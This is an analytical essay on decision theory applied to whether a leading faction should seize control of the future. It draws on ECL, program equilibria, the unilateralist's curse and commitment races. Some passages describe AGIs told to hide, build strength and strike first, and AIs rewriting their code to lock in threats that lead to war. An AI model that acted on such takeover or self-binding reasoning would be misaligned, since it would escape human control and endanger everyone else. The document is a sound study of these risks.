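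*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes this kind of restraint as something like "cooperating with your past self". A leader might deny that it owes its past self anything. Schwarz would say it is rational to take the better option in front of you. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, he recommends taking both, since that guarantees an extra $1,000, even though almost everyone who takes just one gets a million dollars. On this view, a leader could admit that factions disposed to share do better on average and still seize power. MacAskill's objection from the bomb case now applies too, provided the leader is sure of the 100 and the 60.

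Factions that want protection from each other's leads should therefore bind themselves while neither knows who is ahead, even if one of them already is. Oesterheld makes this point about counterfactual mugging, where committing to pay is still worthwhile after the coin has landed if you haven't seen it. He also suggests that civilizations might conceal their strength because, if they all advertised it, the strongest would realize that it was dominant and lose its reason to be friendly. But each faction is tempted to find out whether it is ahead, and if one does so secretly, only the other is still choosing without knowing.

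### Leaders in distant civilizations

A leader that won't ignore its position may still have reason to share power if there are other leaders like it. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) means cooperating with distant agents you cannot affect, because your choice is evidence about theirs. The universe may contain a vast number of civilizations too far away for us ever to contact, including some where one faction has a lead over its rivals and is deciding whether to use it. The secular leader may therefore have counterparts after all, including religious leaders with power over secular rivals. If it shares power here, it should expect that more of them share power there, which is good by its own values if it cares what happens to secular people elsewhere.

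The faction that the leading faction spares never has to repay it, just as Carol never has to repay Alice in Finnveden's circle of three people. Oesterheld has a similar example with six players in a ring, each of whom can either take $2 or give the next player $5.

The players can also be arranged in a line instead of a ring, with the strongest at the front. Each can help the player behind but not the player in front. If the line is long and nobody knows their place, each player probably has somebody in front, so cooperation still makes sense for players who think alike. Once they know their places, the first player defects because nobody is in front to help her. The second player realizes this and defects too, and so on down the line. A leading faction with one powerless rival is like the first player in a line of two, because its rival can't help it.

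The leading faction might, however, be weaker than others it has not yet met. Oesterheld imagines the ruler of an advanced civilization that has just met a primitive one. The ruler's advisers laugh at its defences and recommend destroying it and taking its resources. In this scenario, most civilizations hide to some extent, so nobody knows which is the strongest. If civilizations decide alike, the ruler has a reason to refuse, since a stronger civilization might someday consider the same advice about the ruler's own. Similarly, a faction that took over the Earth could later meet a stronger civilization.

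Most distant leaders will think differently from the secular leader, but Oesterheld argues that large numbers can make up for weak correlations. Suppose 99.99% of agents decide in ways that have nothing to do with your choice. If a billion agents remain, and your cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, you should expect ten million more of them to do so. He distinguishes this from betting on a tiny chance of a huge reward. If a box contains a million balls and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, you can be nearly certain that it contains many blue balls. The comparison holds only if the correlations are mostly independent of one another. If instead there is a small chance that your choice is evidence about everyone, and a large chance that it is evidence about nobody, cooperating is again a bet on a small chance of a huge reward.

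Even a large number of distant leaders doesn't guarantee that restraint is the better choice, because the secular leader's choice is also evidence about leaders who share its values. Each time a secular leader shares power with a religious rival, secular values lose 40 points. Each time a religious leader shares power with a secular rival, they gain 50. Suppose there are a million distant leaders of each kind, every one with a rival that holds the opposite values. If the secular leader's restraint makes leaders of both kinds one percentage point more likely to share, its values gain 500,000 points and lose 400,000, both far more than the 40 points it gives up at home.

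Now suppose that its choice is weaker evidence about leaders with opposing values.

| Increase in sharing among like-minded leaders | Increase in sharing among opposing leaders | Points lost | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1 percentage point | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 0.9 percentage points | 400,000 | 450,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 0.7 percentage points | 400,000 | 350,000 |

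In the last row, the leader should seize power, and adding civilizations strengthens the case for doing so. With equal numbers of each kind of leader, its correlation with opposing leaders must be at least 80% as strong as its correlation with like-minded ones for restraint to be the better choice. DiGiovanni's suggestion that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values is therefore a serious problem for restraint. Oesterheld thinks that values and ways of deciding are largely separate, since an agent can apply the same decision theory to almost any goal. He expects some connection in practice but doubts that it is strong enough to matter much. Neither has a measurement showing whether the ratio is above or below 80%.

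Treutlein derives a general version of this comparison. In his model, an agent adds what it achieves for itself to what it expects everyone else to achieve for it. When there are very many agents, what it achieves for itself becomes negligible. A compromise then benefits an agent if the gains it expects from agents of other types are greater than the losses it expects from agents of its own type. The agent weights both by how common it believes each type to be, given its own type.

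A leader's own values may be evidence about what other leaders value. Suppose the secular leader concludes that three-quarters of leaders are secular, perhaps because secular societies develop faster. If its choice is equally strong evidence about all of them, its values would lose 30 points from sharing (three-quarters of 40) and gain only 12.5 (a quarter of 50), so it should seize power. Sharing is better only if less than about 56% of leaders are secular. The limit is the same as under UDT because the share of civilizations in which a faction's values lead replaces the faction's original odds of leading in the calculation.

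Treutlein also considers two types of agent with different values that can invest in each other's goals, and examines how their gains from trade change as each type comes to think the other is rarer. If value grows with the square root of resources, the gains shrink roughly with the square of the probability each agent assigns to the other type, so halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gains. The gains shrink more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources, because each side then cares much less about the last part of its own share.

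Treutlein also shows that such cooperation can be stable. In what the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn called a dependency equilibrium, every action an agent might take has the highest expected value available, given what the action implies about everybody else. He proves that any outcome that improves on everyone acting separately can be an equilibrium of this kind. Leaders could therefore all share power without any of them having an evidential reason to stop. But many other outcomes, including lopsided ones, can also be dependency equilibria, so a leader can't tell from the proof which to expect.

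### One set of values for every cooperator

Leaders who cooperate in this way might do more than give their rivals half. Oesterheld argues that all cooperators should pursue the same goal, a weighted sum of everyone's values:

*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ.

Each *u* is one cooperator's values expressed as a score, and each λ is that score's weight. He calls *u*\* a compromise utility function.

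His reason is that any favouritism wastes opportunities. Suppose two cooperators can each use a galaxy to produce 10 points for themselves or 11 for the other. If both give their own values 20% extra weight, each counts its own 10 points as 12 and chooses them over the other's 11. If neither favours itself, both end up with 11. As long as they favour themselves at all, they will miss some trades like this. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives the idea a formal basis. If a compromise ranks uncertain prospects consistently, and ranks one at least as high as another whenever everybody likes it at least as much, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Treutlein shows that agents have to maximize the same sum to reach an outcome that can't be improved for one of them without hurting another.

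Neither result determines the weights. Even a sum that gives all the weight to the leader's values satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise, possibly adjusted for the resources they bring. He objects to scoring everyone's best outcome as 1 and worst as 0 and then weighting them equally, because this would force a millionaire to spend half her money on a beggar's wishes and get little in return, so she would have no reason to take part.

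If the compromise weights each faction's values by the power it holds now, the leader's powerless rival may get very little. The rival gets more if the weights depend on the power that each side could have expected before anyone led. Oesterheld favours setting the weights from that earlier position, so a leader that wants to practise ECL still has to decide how early a point to use. He thinks new information about one planet shouldn't change the weights much, because the compromise covers the whole universe and a value system that is weak here may be strong elsewhere.

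The leader's cooperation may not extend to the local rival. Oesterheld argues that cooperators can safely leave out agents who don't cooperate on the basis of correlated decisions, because that rule excludes no cooperators. If the religious faction rejects the whole idea, this reasoning gives the leader a reason to help the values of cooperators elsewhere, but not to help that faction in particular. Some of those cooperators may be religious, but their religion might have little in common with the local faction's.

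### What the leader has to believe

Distant counterparts, however many there are, give a leader no reason for restraint if it accepts only CDT, but they may outweigh everything else if it is unsure about decision theory. Suppose there are equal numbers of distant leaders of both kinds, and the leader's restraint is evidence that sharing among them is one percentage point more common. Seizing power is better by 40 points under CDT, whatever the size of the universe, but restraint is better under EDT once there are more than 400 leaders of each kind, and its advantage grows as their number increases. If the leader has only 1% credence in EDT and weights each theory's stakes by its credence in that theory, 40,000 leaders of each kind are enough to justify sharing.

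This reverses what hedging recommended when there were only two factions, but it holds only if the evidence about opposing leaders is nearly as strong as the evidence about like-minded ones. If it is only 70% as strong, EDT agrees with CDT that the leader should seize power, so hedging gives the leader no reason to refrain.

Physicists have proposed several theories on which the universe is large enough to contain huge numbers of civilizations, and on most of the theories that Oesterheld considers, it contains infinitely many. Simple addition doesn't work in an infinite universe, because if infinitely many rivals are spared either way, sparing more of them doesn't obviously improve the total. A leader therefore needs a way to compare infinite worlds before it can use the figures above.

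The argument also requires the leader to care about distant events. A religious leader who wants God worshipped everywhere might, but one who wants only to rule the holy land does not. Oesterheld imagines a species that is very good at decision theory but cares only about its own members, who can't survive in our part of the universe. We could do nothing for them, so we have no reason to include them. He concedes that people generally care more about what is near. They would rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond but give little to distant charities. Even faint concern can be enough when there are trillions of civilizations, but their number makes no difference to a leader who gives them no weight.

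Some people also think their duties concern their own actions. A leading faction that believes God has commanded it to establish his law here may not accept that better results elsewhere would excuse disobedience. Oesterheld replies that people who follow such rules usually want others to follow them too. Someone who refuses to kill, for example, also wants fewer murders. But the faction would then be disobeying God to increase obedience elsewhere, and many believers would regard that as a sin.

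Finally, cooperators need some idea of what the others value and some means of providing it. We can make broad guesses about distant civilizations, for example that many would dislike suffering, but we can't consult them. Oesterheld thinks approximate knowledge is good enough, since a guess that misses one group's values may still serve another's. Sharing power with a neighbour is one of the easier ways to cooperate, because the leader only has to suppose that other leaders face a similar choice and doesn't need to know what distant civilizations value.

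### Seizing power on behalf of the compromise

Forethought thinks ECL could influence even someone who already rules the world. Without ECL, dictators would spend their resources on goods that only they value, such as simulations of themselves. But if a dictator spends a dollar on something widely valued instead, that is evidence that correlated agents across the universe do the same, and the dictator benefits from all of it. Spending the dollar on private goods is evidence that the others buy private goods too, but theirs are worthless to the dictator. Forethought suggests that one dollar could be matched by more than 10³⁰ dollars elsewhere. With so many agents, even a 1% correlation could matter a great deal.

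The authors disagree about how large the effect is because they disagree about how closely people's private values are tied to the way they decide. They also say the effect depends on whether a ruler accepts this kind of decision theory. Their claim concerns how dictators would use their power, so it gives a leader no direct reason not to become one. It may even provide an excuse. If the secular leader intends to fund goods that everyone values and expects its rival to spend half the future on monuments to a prophet, it can tell itself that taking the rival's half would be better for everyone.

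Stein-Perlman concedes something similar in *Considerations for growing the pie*. He thinks that seeking power for the sake of the compromise, instead of one's own preferences, would remove the decision-theoretic objection to it, most of the objection that other people's considered values matter in themselves, and some of the objection that one might be wrong. It would do little about the practical problem of losing other people's support. He holds all this only weakly. The decision-theoretic objection would no longer apply because, if every leader seized power and then served the same weighted sum of values, each might do at least as well by its own values as if they had all shared power.

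It would still be seizure, and the leader would also set the weights and judge its own performance. The secular faction would hardly accept a rule that let its rival seize power whenever the rival believed it was acting for everyone, so the rule fails the test of whether a faction would accept it if its rival followed it. Oesterheld also thinks that only sincere attempts to help are evidence that others are sincerely trying to help. A leader that talks about the compromise while favouring itself should expect distant leaders to be doing the same.

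Even a sincere leader may change its mind once nobody can stop it. Oesterheld raises this worry about a civilization that discovers how to reprogram the laws of the universe and is then tempted to stop compromising. Suppose that a single ruler who kept to the compromise could make the future worth 65 to each faction, because the factions would no longer threaten each other. If the ruler breaks its word, it gets 100 and its rival gets 10. When each faction is equally likely to lead, letting the leader rule is better in expectation than sharing power if rulers keep their word more than half the time. But a faction that already knows it will be ruled would need to be at least 91% sure that its ruler would keep its word before it preferred this arrangement to an equal share.

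Oesterheld's practical advice weighs against takeovers. He recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, because many value systems would probably benefit from them. If enough cooperators also dislike being ruled without their consent, the weighted sum includes that dislike, and a leader acting on the sum would have to count it against seizing power.

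## Rivals who would seize anyway, and restraint made conditional

Correlation protects a faction only from rivals who decide as it does. A real contest for control would probably also include rivals whose choices are independent of the faction's own.

Suppose some of the secular faction's rivals always make the same choice it does, while five others each try to seize power with probability *s*, independently of everyone else. If the secular faction seizes, the rivals that mirror it do too, and the general scramble is worth 20 to it. If it holds back, everyone else does too with probability (1 − *s*)⁵, which is worth 60. Otherwise another faction takes control, which is worth 10. Holding back is therefore worth 10 + 50(1 − *s*)⁵ on average. This is more than 20 only if (1 − *s*)⁵ exceeds 0.2, so *s* must be below about 27%.

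| Chance that each independent rival seizes | Chance that none of the five does | Restraint | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 49 | 20 |
| 10% | 59% | 40 | 20 |
| 20% | 33% | 26 | 20 |
| 30% | 17% | 18 | 20 |
| 40% | 8% | 14 | 20 |

With only one independent rival, the limit is 80%. With ten it is 15%, and with fifty it is about 3%.

Several simplifications affect these figures. A scramble always scores 20 here, but each contender is less likely to win when there are more of them. If having more contenders lowers the score to 12, restraint is worthwhile up to 47%. If the faction is strong enough to expect 30, the limit is 17%. The five rivals also may not be independent of one another. If the same news would lead them all to seize, the chance that none of them does is 1 − *s*, and the limit rises to 80%. Real rivals are not perfect mirrors, either. If a single rival whose correlation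 with the faction is 0.6, at a base rate of 0.5, replaces the mirrors, the limit falls to 16%.

Independent rivals weaken the case for restraint in a way that an aggressive but similar rival does not. In the case of a single rival, general aggressiveness lowered the correlation needed for restraint. But when there are several rivals and even one independent rival seizes power, the faction and the rivals who decide as it does lose whatever they would have gained by holding back together.

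### Leaving the future to the least scrupulous

If only the factions with scruples hold back, the future may go to one that has none. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, AI safety researcher Seth Herd imagines several groups that each control an AGI that follows orders and can improve itself. Any of them could tell its system to hide, build up its strength and attack, and the first to do so would probably win. In the comments, he adds that the worst person tends to attack first, because more ethical people hesitate to risk mass destruction. Herd acknowledges good arguments that this isn't inevitable. His scenario also depends on his assumption that attackers have a large advantage over defenders.

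The running example gives a rival's victory 10 points, which may be too many if the winner is unusually cruel. If the score is 0, restraint is worthwhile only if each of the five independent rivals has less than a 20% chance of seizing power. At −50, the limit is 9%. But the same cruel rival could also win a scramble, so the faction has to lower the scramble's score too. Lowering it from 20 to −10 raises the limit from 9% to 18%. The rival's cruelty is a reason to seize power only to the extent that seizing would keep that rival out.

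Wei Dai describes the same kind of exploitation in a large population. Most members follow timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT, or UDT. A few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. When random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma, the followers of CDT do better. Dai calls this puzzle "2TDT-1CDT", after a game with two followers of TDT and one of CDT. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists it among the problems that made him doubt whether UDT is on the right track.

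Suppose the correlated factions all choose alike and followers of CDT always seize. If the correlated factions are half the population, then with the running example's scores each expects 35 from holding back, the average of 60 (when its opponent also holds back) and 10 (when its opponent seizes). If they all seized, everyone would get 20. So they hold back, even though they know some of their opponents will exploit them.

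| Share of correlated factions | Their average score | Average score of CDT followers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55 | 92 |
| 50% | 35 | 60 |
| 25% | 22.5 | 40 |
| Below 20% | 20 | 20 |

Holding back is the best choice for the correlated factions as long as they make up more than a fifth of the population, but throughout that range the exploiters do better than the correlated factions. If success attracts followers, the population will drift towards exploiters until the correlated factions seize power too.

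Wei Dai worries that a CDT follower in this population has good reason not to become more like a UDT follower, which makes it hard to call UDT a clear advance. One commenter replied that it is always an advantage if others think your choices are correlated with theirs when you know they aren't, much as it is to be able to cheat when everyone else believes cheating is impossible. Another compared the exploiter to a rock in a game of chicken. The rock "wins" because any sensible driver swerves to avoid it, but that doesn't make it a model of good reasoning. Wei Dai answered that a rock has no decision theory, so the comparison doesn't remove the puzzle.

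Even if the commenters are right about decision theory, the correlated factions still lose 50 points whenever they meet an exploiter. A faction can't easily join the exploiters either, because similar factions may decide to do the same. The correlated factions could threaten to seize unless the others reform, but when they are half the population, they would each lose 15 points by carrying out the threat. The threat also wouldn't deter fanatics who seize whatever the consequences. A better remedy would be to make it possible to tell correlated factions from exploiters.

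### A reason for restraint that needs no correlation

Although a larger number of independent rivals weakens the case for restraint in the ways described so far, it strengthens the case in one respect. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some drastic step alone. Each estimates how good the step would be, with some random error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. Whether anyone takes the step therefore depends on the most optimistic agent. If each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

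In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the step has a true value of −1 and the errors in agents' estimates have a standard deviation of 1. One agent acting alone would mistakenly take the step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so rises to about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. Nobody in the example is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues also give the case of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. His decision was enough to introduce them, even though many other people could have done so and hadn't.

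"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that when several people could each take the same step alone, each should become less willing to do so. One way to follow this principle is for each agent to assume that its own decision settles the matter. That would happen only if everyone else had judged the step to be a mistake, which is evidence that it is one. If the step's true value and the errors in agents' estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four agents only if it is above 1. Agents who can communicate might pool their information or take a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting, though it would not correct that person's own errors.

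This reason for restraint works under CDT, because it concerns how likely the act is to be a mistake. Similarity among the agents weakens it, although similarity strengthens the argument from correlation. If all five agents made the same error, the chance of a harmful step would fall from 58% to 16%, so the curse is worst among agents who judge independently.

In the model, however, the step has the same value whoever takes it, whereas a religious takeover is worth 100 to one faction and 10 to the other. The model therefore applies most directly to people on the same side. Suppose five secular generals share their faction's values and can each launch a seizure alone. If a seizure would be a mistake by those values, and each general has a 16% chance of misjudging it, the faction will probably seize power even though most of its generals would have held back.

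Rival factions face some of the same factual questions, such as how much a fight would destroy. The faction most willing to seize power may simply have the lowest estimate of the damage. It should become more cautious if it learns that better-informed rivals considered the same question and held back, unless they held back for other reasons.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't obviously favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought that was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. They reply that successful acts of defiance may be more memorable than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that a bias towards acting alone did some good. In any case, past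 acts of useful defiance are a poor guide to seizing lasting control, because critics and successors can correct a mistaken leak or theory but not a ruler whose power is permanent.

The curse also affects agreements that any one party can spoil. If ten factions must all approve a settlement, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the settlement fails about 40% of the time. A rule such as "hold back only if every other faction does" has this weakness, because one small faction could set off a scramble that nobody else wanted.

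### Stopping others without taking over

A faction that doesn't try to seize power keeps its right to defend itself, so it can help stop rivals who do try. In the case with five independent rivals, suppose the factions that hold back can stop each attempt half the time, without harm to themselves. Restraint is then better than a scramble as long as each independent rival has less than a 55% chance of trying, up from 27% when no attempts can be stopped. If they can stop about 73% of attempts, restraint is better even when all five rivals are certain to try. These figures are too favourable to restraint if stopping an attempt would do serious damage.

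A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* objected that if the first group to attack in Herd's scenario can win and then prevent anyone from displacing it, a well-meaning group could have used the same capabilities to stop everyone else. Herd replied that doing so might still be difficult and bloody, and that the worst person might be the one to do it. He places some hope in a small number of groups with similar values acting together. His closest comparison is the nuclear standoff, which he notes has lasted so far with only nine participants. He also considers a loose coalition that watches everyone for signs of a hidden attack, but dislikes what that might do to privacy.

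A coalition that can stop every seizure can probably also carry one out. It stays on the side of restraint by stopping its own members too and leaving everybody's share of the future open to bargaining. The religious faction might accept a joint force with orders to stop any takeover, including a religious one, but it would not accept the same force under secular command. A coalition can reasonably treat those who refuse its rules differently from those who accept them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each alter the world's climate. Four agree to be bound by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that excluding the fifth from the vote might be fair and would give nations a reason to accept the outcome.

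Timing is a harder problem. The rule "hold back unless attacked" lets a faction respond to an actual attempt, but if the first strike wins, the response comes too late. Factions would then want to act when they see a rival preparing, although the preparations may be purely defensive. They can act early without attacking an innocent rival only if each can see what the other intends.

### Restraint that responds to the rival's

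Game theorists have worked out what would be possible if each side could see how the other decides. In a program equilibrium, a term from a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, players submit computer programs instead of choosing moves. Each program takes the other's text as input and chooses a move. Suppose both factions submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, seize." Both then hold back and get 60. If one faction submits anything else, its rival's program seizes, so that faction can get at most 20.

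Tennenholtz and others proved that such programs can support any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself (20 in the running example). This works even under CDT. The exploiters in Wei Dai's puzzle would lose their advantage, because each program responds to the program the other faction actually submitted.

The identical-text rule is fragile, though. Two factions whose programs do the same thing but are worded differently would fight. A program that instead simulates its rival may never finish, because the rival could be simulating it in return.

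Barasz and colleagues (2014), including Christiano and Yudkowsky, found a way round both problems in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their basic program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if you can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" in a suitable formal system, you can also prove X in that system.

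1. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If X were provable, each program would find the proof and would therefore cooperate, making X true.
3. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove step 2 without yet knowing whether X is provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

The programs don't need the same wording or goals to cooperate. A rival can't exploit one of them, provided that the formal system proves only true statements, because the program cooperates only when it has proof that its opponent will. But it also cooperates with opponents that cooperate unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues describe another program that cooperates with others of its kind but exploits unconditional cooperators. Proofs therefore protect factions that make their restraint conditional, but not factions that would refrain from seizing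 power whatever their rivals did.

Both approaches require each side to see the other's whole program, and the second also requires it to prove things about that program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* replaces the full text with a single number showing how different the two programs are. In its simplest example, each side submits only a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the reported difference is no larger than the threshold. The reported difference is the actual difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate.

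A player could try to cheat slightly by lowering its threshold to 0.9, which makes its agent defect 20% of the time. But this also raises the reported difference, so the other agent defects 10% of the time. In the paper's game, the other side's cooperation is worth three times what a player gains by defecting, so cheating isn't worthwhile.

The running example is less favourable because full restraint is not stable. A faction that lowers its threshold from 1 to 0.9 raises its expected score from 60 to 62.4. The best threshold the two factions can sustain with this measure is two-thirds each, at which they hold back two-thirds of the time and expect a score of about 53. Reducing the noise doesn't help, because it increases the effect of a small threshold change on both factions by the same proportion.

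A different measure could do better. The paper proves that for any outcome in which each side gets at least what it could guarantee itself, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. Such outcomes can be very unequal. One faction could always hold back while its rival seized 80% of the time, giving them 20 and 92 points respectively, and with a suitably odd measure neither would gain by changing its program. A second theorem rules out unequal results for the best equilibrium if the measure treats the two sides alike and meets some other conditions. But it covers only games in which the benefit of defecting is the same whatever the other side does. Seizing power gains a faction 40 points if its rival holds back and 10 if the rival seizes, so the theorem doesn't apply to these factions.

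The paper also tests whether learning programs can find such equilibria. Pairs of neural networks played a more complicated prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation gave each −1 and mutual defection gave each −5. Networks that started from random settings and took turns learning to do as well as possible against each other generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents, before training against the other network. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average score across all 28 was about −2.8. The networks needed the first stage to learn to cooperate, and they cooperated almost fully after it, but in the second stage they drifted towards the kind of slight cheating that is also advantageous in the running example.

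### What human factions can use instead

Human factions have no equivalent of a submitted program, which itself acts and which nobody can alter after submission. A rival can read a faction's constitution, but the people who act on it can reinterpret or ignore it. There is also no accepted way to measure how similarly two governments or movements would decide. If the factions handed the decision to AI systems, they would at least have programs to exchange, though it is very difficult to prove anything about how a large neural network will behave.

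Rival factions can make their restraint depend on what they can observe, such as troop movements, stocks of weapons or reports from inspectors. They can also proceed in stages, with each side giving up part of its capacity to seize power and waiting for the other to do the same. The side that goes first then risks only the capacity it gives up in one stage, as long as no single stage gives the other side a decisive advantage.

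Something similar happened among AI companies in September 2026, though the stakes were much smaller than control of the future. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for competitors. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat (September 2026) in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Later that month all three companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit (September 2026) covered in *"Robust Internal Control"*, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.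 Altman was openly reciprocating a promise he already knew about, so his pledge is no evidence that he and Amodei would choose alike in secret. Embedded evaluators could, however, provide some of the visibility that conditional restraint needs.

### The race to commit first

A faction has to be able to bind itself to make its restraint conditional, and it can use the same ability to back an unfair demand instead of a fair rule. Suppose mutual restraint gives two factions, one religious and one secular, 120 points to divide. The religious faction announces that it will seize power unless it gets 80, and has made it impossible for itself to back down. If the secular faction considers only the consequences, it will accept 40, because a fight would give it 20. The secular faction would have got the 80 if it had made the same demand first.

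Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who choose only by expected consequences are both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, however those threats came about. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Committing earlier helps only if the opponent learns of it before making its own commitment, so an agent may even gain by refusing to find out what its opponent has done.

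The danger is that both will commit without knowing what the other has committed to. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than Nash's bargaining solution would give as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which each side gets the same proportion of the most it could hope for. The standards differ only slightly, but when the two systems meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

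Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents who foresee this may not choose a better commitment, because the pressure to commit early pushes them to do so before they have thought enough to find one. People seldom carry out ruinous threats today, but he says this is because they find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI could do so by changing its code. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. For human factions, the difficulty of binding oneself is some protection, though it also makes conditional restraint harder to arrange.

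Correlation is more useful against this race than against seizure itself. With the scores above, a faction gets 80 if it alone commits to the larger share, 60 if neither does, 40 if only its rival does, and 20 if both do. Committing early is better only if the rival waits. When rivals are equally likely to wait or commit, any positive correlation makes waiting the better choice under EDT. When 80% of rivals wait, the correlation has to be at least 0.23, half of what a faction needs to justify not seizing power at the same base rate. Two factions too different to trust each other not to seize power might still be similar enough to avoid rushing into demands.

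There is no agreed solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first proposed that agents avoid simulating each other until they have committed, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. He still thought his approach might stop a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

A faction can limit the damage by making its response proportionate. Suppose the secular faction considers 60 each fair, and its rival demands 65. If the secular faction always refuses, both get 20. It could instead commit to refusing 12% of the time, so that the rival expects 59.6, slightly less than it would have got by asking for 60. The secular faction expects 50.8. A demand for 80 would require it to refuse just over a third of the time. The rival gains nothing by asking for too much, and an honest disagreement about fairness lowers each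 side's expected result by a few points instead of making war certain. The rule deters the rival only if the rival learns of it before committing to its own demand and believes that the faction will go through with a refusal when the random draw requires one.
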